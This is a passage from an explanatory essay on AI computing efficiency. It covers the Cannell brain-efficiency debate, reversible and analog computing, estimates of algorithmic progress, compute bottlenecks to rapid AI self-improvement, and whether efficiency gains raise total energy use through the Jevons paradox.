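The dispute led to a contest. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) offered money to people who advanced the technical debate, whichever side they were on. More than 100 comments followed. The organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, named four winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023): Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, a commenter called spxtr, and Ege Erdil, one of the three researchers behind the CMOS estimate. Each received $150, part of it from Cannell.

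Erdil suggested testing the tile model on an ordinary cable, and spxtr did the calculation for 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable.

1. A signal of 1 watt goes in at one end. According to the cable's specifications, 0.094 watts come out at the other, so 0.906 watts turn into heat.
2. Given the thermal noise in the cable, a standard formula from information theory puts its capacity at about 160 billion bits per second.
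3. Dividing the heat by the number of bits and the length gives about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

Cannell's limit for wires was about 10 femtojoules, 200 times higher. The formula gives the most that any equipment could send down the cable. Real equipment would send less, but the margin is wide. Cannell replied that he never meant the limit to cover every wire. Coaxial cable is thousands of times too thick to connect transistors on a chip.

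Gietelink Oldenziel was at first sympathetic to Cannell and had given a talk on his ideas. He came to think the tile model was probably invalid, though he described himself as a layman on these questions. He still found Cannell's points about design trade-offs valuable.

### What Cannell's claim covers

During the debate, Cannell said that by "thermodynamic limits" he almost always meant the limits of conventional computation, by machines that erase bits as they go, as brains and present chips do. He conceded that he should have said so more consistently. He also withdrew the word "fundamental" from his description of wire energy. He still argues that thin, fast, densely packed wires use about this much energy, and that a designer can save energy only by giving up one of those advantages. As evidence, he notes that evolution and chip engineering produced similar energy use with completely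 different materials.

With that qualification, much of the disagreement disappears. Cannell thinks graphics chips are one to two orders of magnitude from their practical limits, and Ho and colleagues estimate just over two. On their figures, the brain at the working value is 24 times below the CMOS limit and hundreds of thousands of times below the Landauer limit. Cannell is therefore roughly right about how the brain compares with the CMOS limit, and Yudkowsky about how it compares with the Landauer limit.

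They still disagree about what a very capable AI could do with the difference. Cannell considers reversible computers irrelevant to a sudden takeoff because nobody knows how to build a practical one. One critic replied that this assumes a superhuman designer would invent nothing new. Another replied that the AI could gain several orders of magnitude by making more chips. The physics supports Cannell about machines that people can build now, but it doesn't support a claim about every machine that anyone could ever build.

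Brains may also have reached physical limits that don't apply to machines. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons, the long fibres that carry spikes, may already be at or close to their physical limit. Engineers can use metal, light or extreme cold instead.

### Computing inside the memory

Neuromorphic hardware imitates the brain by storing each weight where it is used. Some versions are digital. Others are analog and use a grid of horizontal and vertical wires, with an adjustable resistor at each crossing that stores a weight. Voltages on the horizontal wires represent the inputs. Each resistor lets through a current proportional to the voltage multiplied by the weight, and the currents add up along the vertical wires. The grid can therefore do thousands of multiplications and additions at once without moving any weights.

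Cannell's calculation for a graphics chip shows how much data movement this could save. A neural network the size of a brain has about 10¹⁵ bits of weights. Moving every bit 3 centimetres from memory to processor takes about 3,000 joules at his figure for the energy used by wires, or about 5,000 at Ho and colleagues' figure of 5 picojoules per bit. A system that did this 100 times a second would draw 300 kilowatts or more. The brain sends only its neurons' signals over such distances, and these are about 10,000 times fewer than the weights.

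Data centres have less to gain, since batching 1,000 copies of a system already cuts the 300 kilowatts to 300 watts per copy.

For the arithmetic itself, Cannell collected published and projected figures for analog accelerators. Most were around 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation at a precision below 8 bits, and the best were near 10⁻¹⁵ at below 4 bits. Rubin's peak figures are 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules for an 8-bit operation and 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a 4-bit one. These figures suggest that analog circuits could use roughly 10 to 70 times less energy per operation. That probably overstates the saving, because Rubin's figures cover a complete chip and a figure for an analog accelerator may cover only the grid.

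Analog circuits also lose their advantage as precision rises. Each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of charge carriers they need, from about 250 at 4 bits to 65,000 at 8 bits and 17 million at 12. The number of transistors in a digital multiplier grows only with the square of the number of bits, so going from 4 bits to 12 takes nine times as many transistors. Cannell estimates that digital circuits overtake analog ones at around 8 bits.

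### Reversible computing and its costs

An ordinary chip connects a wire straight to the power supply to charge it and to ground to empty it, and the energy turns into heat. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually and later lets the charge flow back to the supply. For a wire with resistance R and capacitance C, the loss from a slow charge lasting time t is about:

> energy lost ≈ C × voltage² × (RC ÷ t)

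Charging the circuit ten times more slowly cuts the energy loss to a tenth, and the loss has no lower limit. But the circuit can return the energy only if it never has to erase information about its earlier states, so its logic must be reversible too.

Running chips slowly is expensive when chips cost more than electricity. At 2026 prices, a 16-bit brain-equivalent costs about $13,500 a year in hardware and $3,500 in electricity. Suppose reversible chips cost the same as ordinary ones, ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation. The same work would take ten times as many chips, at $135,000 a year, and would save about $3,150 on electricity. The physical footprint would shift from power stations to chip factories. Reversible computing makes economic sense only if chips become very cheap or power very scarce. Chips could become that cheap, and Ho and colleagues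 point out that energy sets a minimum price for computing however cheap the hardware gets.

A reversible program also needs more memory, because it can't discard its intermediate results. Charles Bennett's remedy is to compute the answer, copy it, and then run the whole program backwards to clear the memory. For a program with 1,024 stages, this takes 2,048 runs of a stage and enough memory for about 1,024 intermediate results. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* lists later papers on how to save memory by taking more time. One of Bennett's schemes clears results along the way and recomputes them when it needs them again. For the same program, it stores at most 11 results at a time but takes about 59,000 runs of a stage, 58 times as many as an ordinary computer needs.

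Errors set a further limit. When heat or a cosmic ray flips a bit, correcting it means erasing the information about what went wrong, and the Landauer limit applies to that erasure. A reversible computer therefore has to make very few errors to keep its advantage. Cannell expects such machines to be larger than a brain and so sensitive to disturbance that they might work well only far from the Sun or somewhere like the dark side of the Moon.

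Cooling makes errors rarer but does not reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator uses 99 joules to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to room temperature, which cancels the saving. *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* therefore proposes a two-part machine. A cold processor would compute reversibly and send its unneeded bits to a warm unit, which could erase them slowly, using many erasers in parallel, without delaying the computation.

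Frank thinks reversible computing is more promising than reducing the energy each erasure uses, because it avoids most erasures. But he says it has overheads, and that anyone judging it has to analyse a concrete mechanism in detail, including the energy that drives and controls it. In 2023, Cannell described the field as Frank and some graduate students.

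## Estimating how far better software cuts the computation needed

Software has improved much faster than chips. Graphics chips have taken about 2.7 years to double their operations per joule. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Over ten years, these rates would multiply a chip's operations per joule by 13 and divide the computation needed for training by about 30,000.

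The eight-month figure is about training, though, and the power a system draws in use depends on how many operations it takes to run. A system that needs less computation to train doesn't always need less to run.

### What each improvement saves

Two rules of thumb give the computation for an ordinary language model:

> FLOP to train ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
>
> FLOP to run, per token ≈ 2 × parameters

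A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which are mostly weights. The computation needed to run a model doesn't depend on how much text it was trained on, so a developer can train a smaller model on more text and get similar ability from fewer operations per token. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this cuts training computation by a factor of two to four for the largest models.

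Better data also reduces the computation needed for training. Developers filter web pages, adjust the mix of sources and add text that other models wrote. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data explains more of the measured progress than new algorithms do. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the eight-month estimate, describes his argument. Better data reduces the computation needed to run a model only if the developer uses it to build a smaller one.

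In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters. Training it took 3 percent as much computation as training BERT, but running it still took about 60 percent as much as running BERT. The 3 percent leaves out the computation used to train BERT, which had to be trained before DistilBERT could imitate it.

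Sparse activation, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, saves operations in both training and running. Mixtral 8x7B has to keep all 47 billion of its parameters in memory, but it uses about 12.9 billion for each token, so it needs roughly a quarter of the operations of a model that uses all 47 billion.

Lower precision leaves the number of operations unchanged but reduces the energy each one uses, so it raises operations per joule in the power identity. The saving is largest when running a model, because developers often train it with longer numbers and shorten them afterwards. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found that each step down in precision to 4-bit numbers cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5.

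### Estimates of yearly progress

Published estimates of how much less training computation the same ability needs each year differ by a factor of 20.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Range | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | 2012 to 2023, without post-training |
| Ho and others, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Leading models, with some post-training |
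| MIRI, 2025 | 16- or 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 | 2023 to 2025, catching up with existing abilities |

The 2024 estimate is based only on how well 231 models predict text from Wikipedia and an older collection, the Penn Treebank. It therefore leaves out post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. It also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower.

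For the 2025 estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single capability score and fitted this equation:

> capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the software. They measured k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly reduction was:

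> e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The range is wide mostly because k, which measures how much added compute improves a model, was estimated from just 12 models. Estimating k from Llama 2 models alone gives a 4-fold reduction in the compute needed, while using only Llama 3.1 models gives a 20-fold reduction. If compute helps less, software must explain more of the observed progress.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher tracked the least training computation that any model had used to reach each of a series of scores on a common index of AI ability. The median score level gave a 16-fold yearly reduction, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement gave about 60-fold.

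Some of the individual results are hard to believe. The 30,000-fold figure comes from a score that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, and Scher agrees that nobody made that much algorithmic progress in a week. Rohin Shah, who helped produce the sixfold estimate, objected that the results varied too widely, that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and that reasoning models move computation from training to running. But he accepted that threefold is too low for catching up, and the two ended with similar forecasts for the following year, 20-fold from Scher and 13-fold from Shah.

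Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower can distil the leader's model and already knows that the ability is achievable. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a similar caution that software may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it creates new ones. The catch-up rate is therefore the better guide to how little compute a present ability could come to need, while the frontier rate is the better guide to what a developer could do with a fixed amount of compute. The Epoch essay's author guesses that overall progress is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

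All of these estimates may credit software with gains that depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The modern transformer was 6.3 times more efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times more efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ gives a factor of over 20,000, and most of that gain comes from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and data. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. If it holds, developers got much of their efficiency by building bigger systems and would have gained far less if they had stayed small.

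### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues directly measured how efficiently models run. They define intelligence per watt as the share of queries a model answers correctly divided by the average power the chip draws while answering.

The tests covered more than 20 "local" models, which use at most 20 billion parameters at a time and can run outside a data centre. The test set had about 500,000 real chatbot prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and 38,500 harder exam questions, each needing a single reply. An answer to a chatbot prompt counted as correct if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a much larger model's answer. Answers to the reasoning and exam questions had to match a reference answer.

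At least one of the local models answered correctly for 88.7 percent of the queries, but to match that figure a user would need to know in advance which model to ask. The best single model answered 71.3 percent correctly.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-OSS-120B | |
| Chip | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | Apple M4 Max | |
| Queries answered correctly | 23.2% | 71.3% | 3.1-fold |
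| Average power, implied by the other figures | 293 watts | 171 watts | 1.7-fold |
| Intelligence per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00418 | 5.3-fold |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the 5.3-fold gain to a 3.1-fold improvement from better models multiplied by a 1.7-fold improvement from better hardware. The improvement from models equals the rise in correct answers, so it is evidence that newer models can do more, not that they need fewer operations to do what older models could. It also can't continue for long on the same queries, because raising the share answered correctly from 71.3 to 100 percent would add only a factor of 1.4.

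Dividing by watts also ignores how long an answer takes. Measured per joule, the gain was 18-fold, of which they attribute a factor of 5.9 to hardware, because newer chips answer faster and draw less power. But the Quadro was already an old chip by 2023. NVIDIA's datasheet for it dates from 2019 and Apple's specifications for the M4 Max from 2024, so the 5.9-fold gain over those five years is about 1.4-fold a year.

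The study also simulated a day's traffic of 80 million queries, with software sending easy queries to small models and hard ones to a large model. If the software chose correctly 80 percent of the time, the system would use 64 percent less energy than if every query went to the large model. Most of the saving came from using smaller models, since the local chips were less efficient than those in data centres.

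### A five-year extrapolation

Suppose a workload draws 10 kilowatts, Cannell's figure for running one brain's worth of computation, and never changes. If software needs 3 times fewer operations each year and hardware does 1.4 times more operations per joule, then after five years:

> 10,000 watts ÷ (3 × 1.4)⁵ ≈ 8 watts

Better software contributes a factor of 243 and better hardware a factor of 5.4. The hardware gain is well within what conventional chips can still achieve. The rate of software improvement matters far more, and small changes in it have large effects on the result.

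| Yearly software gain | Power after five years |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 245 watts |
| 2-fold | 58 watts |
| 3-fold | 8 watts |
| 6-fold | 0.24 watts |
| 10-fold | 0.02 watts |

The threefold rate comes from training, so applying it to a running system requires separate evidence. A study of AI prices that Scher cites provides some. It estimates that better software cut the cost of running AI at a given level of performance about threefold each year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

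But a model that takes less computation to train can cost more to run. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher with a tenth of the training computation, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token. A system designed to reduce training computation in this way could draw more power.

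Several of the savings can't repeat indefinitely. Developers who have moved from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers can halve the length only twice more, to a single bit. Distillation needs a larger model to learn from, so it reduces the computation needed for existing abilities but can't produce the first system with a given ability. If gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute would also slow software progress.

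Any task also requires some minimum number of operations, though nobody knows what it is for general thinking. If the 10 kilowatts supply one brain-equivalent at the start, the extrapolation requires software that does the same work with about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is less than half the lowest figure in Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Such software may be possible, because his figures are amounts that would be enough, rather than the least that would be needed, but the past rate of progress is only weak evidence for it.

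### The compute needed to find better software

The trend could also speed up. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said in May 2026 that AIs could find far more efficient minds. Human learning suggests there is room for this. At the working value, thirty years of human learning take about a hundredth of the computation used to train a leading model, although evolution gave humans a head start.

How quickly AIs could find such designs depends partly on compute, because researchers usually discover what works by running experiments, which need compute. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

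Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a formula that economists use for production:

> Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is the amount of AI research labour, all measured relative to today. The weight α is 0.5, and ρ describes how well labour can replace compute. When ρ is below zero and compute stays fixed, extra labour helps less and less. As L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 32 times today's pace if ρ is −0.2.

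| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times more labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | No ceiling |

The ceiling of roughly 30 is Forethought's illustration. Critics at Epoch AI expect a lower ceiling, citing a study of American manufacturing whose results correspond to a ρ of −0.4, which limits progress to about 6 times today's pace.

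Forethought answers that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands or more. Those cases also involve more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever is abundant, which moves ρ closer to zero, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days.

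Its most specific reply is that the scarce input is experiments, not compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A critic can respond that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative. Forethought points out that the world had enough compute for fewer and fewer of those over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet software progress did not slow down.

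That reply is weaker if the progress came from scaling up. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the largest past algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Small experiments can also mislead. Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas looked good at small scale but failed at large scale.

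Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that a shortage of compute slows progress only after several orders of magnitude of improvement. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could make training at least 100,000 times more efficient in under a year. The Epoch essay predicts stronger bottlenecks, but still puts the chance of a similar gain at about 15 percent.

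Even a low limit on the pace of software progress would leave room for large savings. At 6 times today's pace, the five years of progress in the extrapolation would take ten months. At 32 times, they would take about eight weeks. Both figures assume that improvements don't get harder to find, but they usually do, so the real times would be longer. Still, the formula limits only how fast software improves. It doesn't limit how little power a finished system could use.

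So far, AI doesn't seem to contribute enough to its own research to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that for this to happen, each one-point rise on Epoch's index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they think the effect is growing.

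If the need to run experiments does limit progress, an AI trying to become more efficient would benefit from more compute while it searched for ways to do so. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies already use a large part of their compute for experiments.

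## Working out whether efficiency lowers or raises total use

The extrapolation that reduced a 10-kilowatt workload to 8 watts assumed that the workload stayed the same. But efficiency makes each task cheaper, and people usually buy more of something when its price falls. Whether total energy use falls or rises depends on how much more they buy.

### The rebound condition

Economists measure the response to a price with the price elasticity, ε, which is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by one percent. If ε is the same at every price, then:

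> demand is proportional to price^(−ε)

Suppose efficiency, in tasks per joule, improves by a factor η, and the price of a task falls in step, so that twice the efficiency means half the price. Demand then grows by a factor of η^ε, while each task needs only 1/η of the energy it did before:

> change in energy use = η^ε ÷ η = η^(ε − 1)

After a fourfold gain in efficiency:

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total energy use |
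|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Doubles | Halves |
| 1 | Grows 4-fold | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | Grows 8-fold | Doubles |

There is a rebound effect in every row. At an elasticity of 0.5, energy use drops to half, when it would have dropped to a quarter if nobody had bought more computing, so the rebound cancels a third of the saving. Above 1, the rebound cancels more than the whole saving, so total energy use rises.

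The idea goes back to *The Coal Question* (1865), in which the English economist William Stanley Jevons considered whether better engines would make Britain's coal last longer. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* quotes the view he opposed, that people could get many times more work out of coal while burning the same amount or less. Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas". He argued that more efficient engines made industry expand, which raised coal consumption. Economists now call this outcome the Jevons paradox, and in the formula it requires an elasticity above 1.

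Jevons believed the same thing happened "as a rule" with new ways of saving fuel. The formula doesn't support a general rule, because elasticity differs between products and can change as a market fills up. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) notes that the economist John Maynard Keynes found Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated".

### When energy is only part of the price

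The formula assumes that the price falls as fast as the energy per task. In general, if the price falls by a factor f and the energy per task by a factor η:

> change in energy use = f^ε ÷ η

For AI hardware, f can be far smaller than η. Electricity is only about 21 percent of the yearly cost of a brain-equivalent at 2026 prices. Chips that did four times as many operations per joule at the same price and speed would therefore cut that cost by only 15 percent.

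| Elasticity | Energy use if the whole price falls 4-fold | Energy use if only the electricity bill does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% of the original | 27% |
| 1 | 100% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 200% | 32% |

When electricity makes up 21 percent of the price, a small gain in efficiency raises energy use only if the elasticity is above about 4.9. A larger gain requires a higher elasticity, because electricity's share of the price shrinks as efficiency improves.

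*Quotes, data and comments*, a collection of extracts from Jevons's book, includes his warning that an improved engine costs more to buy and maintain than a simple one. The buyer has to weigh "capital against current expenditure", and an engine that saves fuel may not make power much cheaper.

Better software lowers the hardware cost per task as well as the electricity cost, because a program that needs a quarter of the operations also needs a quarter of the chip time. The simple formula therefore applies, and a software gain can raise total energy use at an elasticity where an equal gain in operations per joule would cut it by two thirds.

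Electricity's share of the price could also rise. Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, predicts in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that automated production of data centres will eventually bring the cost of intelligence close to the cost of electricity. If that happened, energy would make up nearly the whole price, and savings in energy per operation would produce the full rebound.

### One agent deciding how much to compute

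The same reasoning works for a single agent, whether a company or an AI system, that weighs what computation is worth to it against what it costs. Suppose the agent uses an amount of energy E at a cost of c per joule. Its computation is C = η × E, and the benefit it gets is B(C). It does best by choosing E to maximise:

> B(η × E) − c × E

A highly capable AI should keep adding energy until the benefit of one more joule equals its cost. Whether better efficiency lowers or raises its total energy use depends on how the benefit, B, rises with the amount of computation, C.

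**Logarithmic benefit.** If B = b × ln C, each doubling of computation adds the same benefit. The best choice is E = b ÷ c, which doesn't depend on η, so the agent uses every efficiency gain for more computation and its energy use stays constant. That constant level can still be large if the agent values computation highly or its power is cheap.

If benefit B follows a power law in computation C, so that B = b × C^α with α between 0 and 1, returns to extra computation still diminish, but more slowly. Energy use then grows with efficiency η as η^(α ÷ (1 − α)). With α = 1/3, doubling the benefit takes eight times the computation, and a fourfold gain in efficiency doubles energy use. An elasticity of 1.5 gives the same result.

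**Saturating benefit.** If B = b × (1 − e^(−C/k)), the benefit approaches a maximum of b and can never pass it. The constant k sets how much computation it takes to get close. The best choice is:

> E = (k ÷ η) × ln(b × η ÷ (k × c))

The logarithm grows slowly while k ÷ η shrinks quickly, so energy use eventually falls almost in proportion to the gain in efficiency.

In the next table, all three agents start at the same energy use. The agent with the saturating benefit starts at 75 percent of its maximum.

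| Gain in efficiency | Logarithmic | Power law, α = 1/3 | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4-fold | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 16-fold | 1 | 4 | 0.19 |
| 64-fold | 1 | 8 | 0.06 |

Even the saturating agent uses more energy at first as efficiency improves. When computation takes a lot of energy, only a little of it is worth running, and better efficiency makes more of it worthwhile. In this formula, energy use rises until the agent has about 63 percent of the maximum benefit, then falls. If the agent started at 17 percent instead of 75, the same fourfold gain would more than double its energy use. A system whose goal will eventually be satisfied may therefore use increasing amounts of energy for a long time first.

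The two sides disagree about the shape of this curve. People who expect an efficient system to need little assume that its benefit from computation saturates and that it already has most of that benefit. People who expect efficiency to encourage growth assume that the benefit follows a power law or something steeper. Both can accept the same estimates of the brain, chips and software, because none of those estimates measures the value of extra computation. Why an AI system's goals might or might not saturate is a separate question.

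### Altman's claim about value

Altman gives the best-known argument for a steep curve. He published "Three Observations" in February 2025, and *Three Observations* makes these claims about the economics of AI:

1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
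3. The social and economic value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential".

He concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

The first claim alone suggests strongly diminishing returns. If value rose in step with intelligence, it would be logarithmic in resources, and energy use would stay constant. The third claim reverses this. Write I for intelligence and R for resources, so that I = ln R. If value grows exponentially with intelligence, then:

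> value = e^(a × I) = e^(a × ln R) = R^a

The exponential undoes the logarithm and leaves a power law. Growth faster than exponential is steeper than any fixed power. For example, if value is e^(I²), it equals R^(ln R), whose exponent rises as resources grow. Past some point, each extra unit of resources is worth more than the last. A buyer facing a fixed price would then never choose to stop buying, and only a shortage of money or supply would limit the total.

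The evidence for the two claims is uneven. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied prices and use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They found that each extra point on an index of model ability is associated with a price about 4 percent higher. Equal steps in ability therefore multiply the price by the same factor, which fits the idea that intelligence is logarithmic in spending. The fit is loose because prices for models with the same score can differ a hundredfold.

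Their data are harder to reconcile with value that rises super-exponentially with intelligence in every use. If a little more intelligence were always worth far more, buyers would mostly choose the best models. In December 2025, the best models scored above 0.7 on the index, but 90 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or below. Programmers bought relatively capable models, while people who wanted translations mostly chose cheap, simple ones, so value seems to level off early for translation.

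Altman could answer that the great value lies in abilities no model has yet, such as finding a cure for cancer. That may be right, but a market for existing models can't test it, and he doesn't measure value in his essay. He also runs a company that needs investors to pay for more compute. In "Abundant Intelligence", from September 2025, he describes a plan for a factory that produces a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

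### Falling prices and dearer frontier models

The price record since 2024 shows both large savings and large increases. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a set of tests. The result is the cost of a complete test run, including the long hidden reasoning of newer models. The paper then estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell among the best-value models.

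| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

A value below 1 would mean that the cost rose, so the result for software engineering is compatible with no fall at all.

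Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even while the cost of reaching any given score falls. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of running a model falls tenfold, but the next small improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the best result costs ten times as much as before.

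So developers at the frontier spent more than they saved. In the power identity, operations per task rose because people asked for better answers, as a steep benefit curve would lead them to do. But the upward trend rests on only five to seven record-setting models per test, and the higher cost of a test run doesn't show how many runs people buy.

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years. But the average price buyers paid per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant during 2025, because they switched to better models as they came out.

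Prices can also fall without any energy savings. On the mathematics test, the price of a given score fell 11.7-fold a year among the best-value models but only 4.7-fold among open-weight models. Anyone can run an open model, so its price stays close to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to growing competition, which reduces the profit on closed models. If the energy per question fell only 4.7-fold while the price fell 11.7-fold, total energy use would rise at any elasticity above 0.63. For the science questions, the gap is small and the threshold is about 0.91.

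### Estimates of the elasticity

Demirer and colleagues also tried to measure the elasticity directly. Simply comparing prices and use is misleading because customers pay more for better models, so the researchers compared different companies selling the same open model on the same day. When one company's price was 1 percent lower, its sales were 1.11 percent higher.

An elasticity of 1.11 would turn a fourfold gain in efficiency into a 16 percent rise in energy use. Statistical uncertainty alone puts the elasticity between 0.68 and 1.54, so energy use could fall by about a third or double. But the estimate is too high for the whole market, because much of the response comes from customers switching to a cheaper seller, which doesn't increase total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore think their result counts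 against a Jevons paradox in the short run.

Daily price changes don't show the long-run effect on use, because a firm can't redesign its products around cheap AI in a day and some uses appear only after years of falling prices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also reports mixed results. Overall demand responded weakly to price, but developers built some very cheap, fast models into so many products that total use of those models rose sharply.

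Higher figures need careful interpretation. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity of 1.42 and describes it as confirming the Jevons paradox. But the number comes from a simulated market in which the price suddenly halves. The paradox there follows from the model's assumptions, so the result is little evidence of how real customers would respond.

Even the price that matters most to customers, what they pay per finished task, is uncertain. A model with cheap tokens may need many more of them to finish the same task. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to track the price of a finished task at constant quality from April 2025. Its best estimate was that the price rose, but the data were too weak to rule out a fall, partly because the token counts all date from the summer of 2026 and had to be used for earlier months too.

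### DeepSeek and the spending that followed

In January 2025, investors had to guess the elasticity of demand for computing quickly, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), rivalled the leading systems at about a tenth of the usual running cost. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) reports that NVIDIA lost $589 billion of its market value on 27 January, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Shares in the power companies Constellation and Vistra also fell sharply.

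Those sales make sense if the elasticity is below 1, so that cheaper AI reduces total demand for chips and electricity. NVIDIA's shares may have fallen for other reasons, such as the fear that rivals could manage without its most expensive chips. The fall in power companies' shares is a clearer sign that investors expected lower demand for energy. *Photons = Tokens*, by contrast, holds that each tenfold cut in cost expands the market more than tenfold, which amounts to assuming an elasticity above 1.

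Big technology companies kept increasing their spending after January 2025. Any investor who sold that month expecting cheap models to soon reduce data centre construction was wrong about the next two years. Lovins reported in May 2025 that the four biggest technology companies were each investing at least $65 billion in data centres that year. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025.

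However, capital spending reflects companies' expectations, which can be too high. Telecommunications companies laid so much optical fibre during the internet boom of the late 1990s that 97 percent of it was still unused in 2002, according to Lovins.

### Forecasts that proved too high

In a paper, the energy analyst Lovins makes the main case against expecting efficiency to raise electricity use. In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, but data centres used 4.4 percent in 2023.

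His most useful example covers the years up to 2018, when the world's data centres increased their computing services by 550 percent and their electricity use by only 6 percent. Services grew 6.5-fold, so energy per unit of service must have fallen about 6.1-fold, almost enough to offset the growth. If prices fell equally fast and nothing else had raised demand, the elasticity would have been about 1.03. The true figure was probably lower, since people were also taking up smartphones and streaming video for other reasons.

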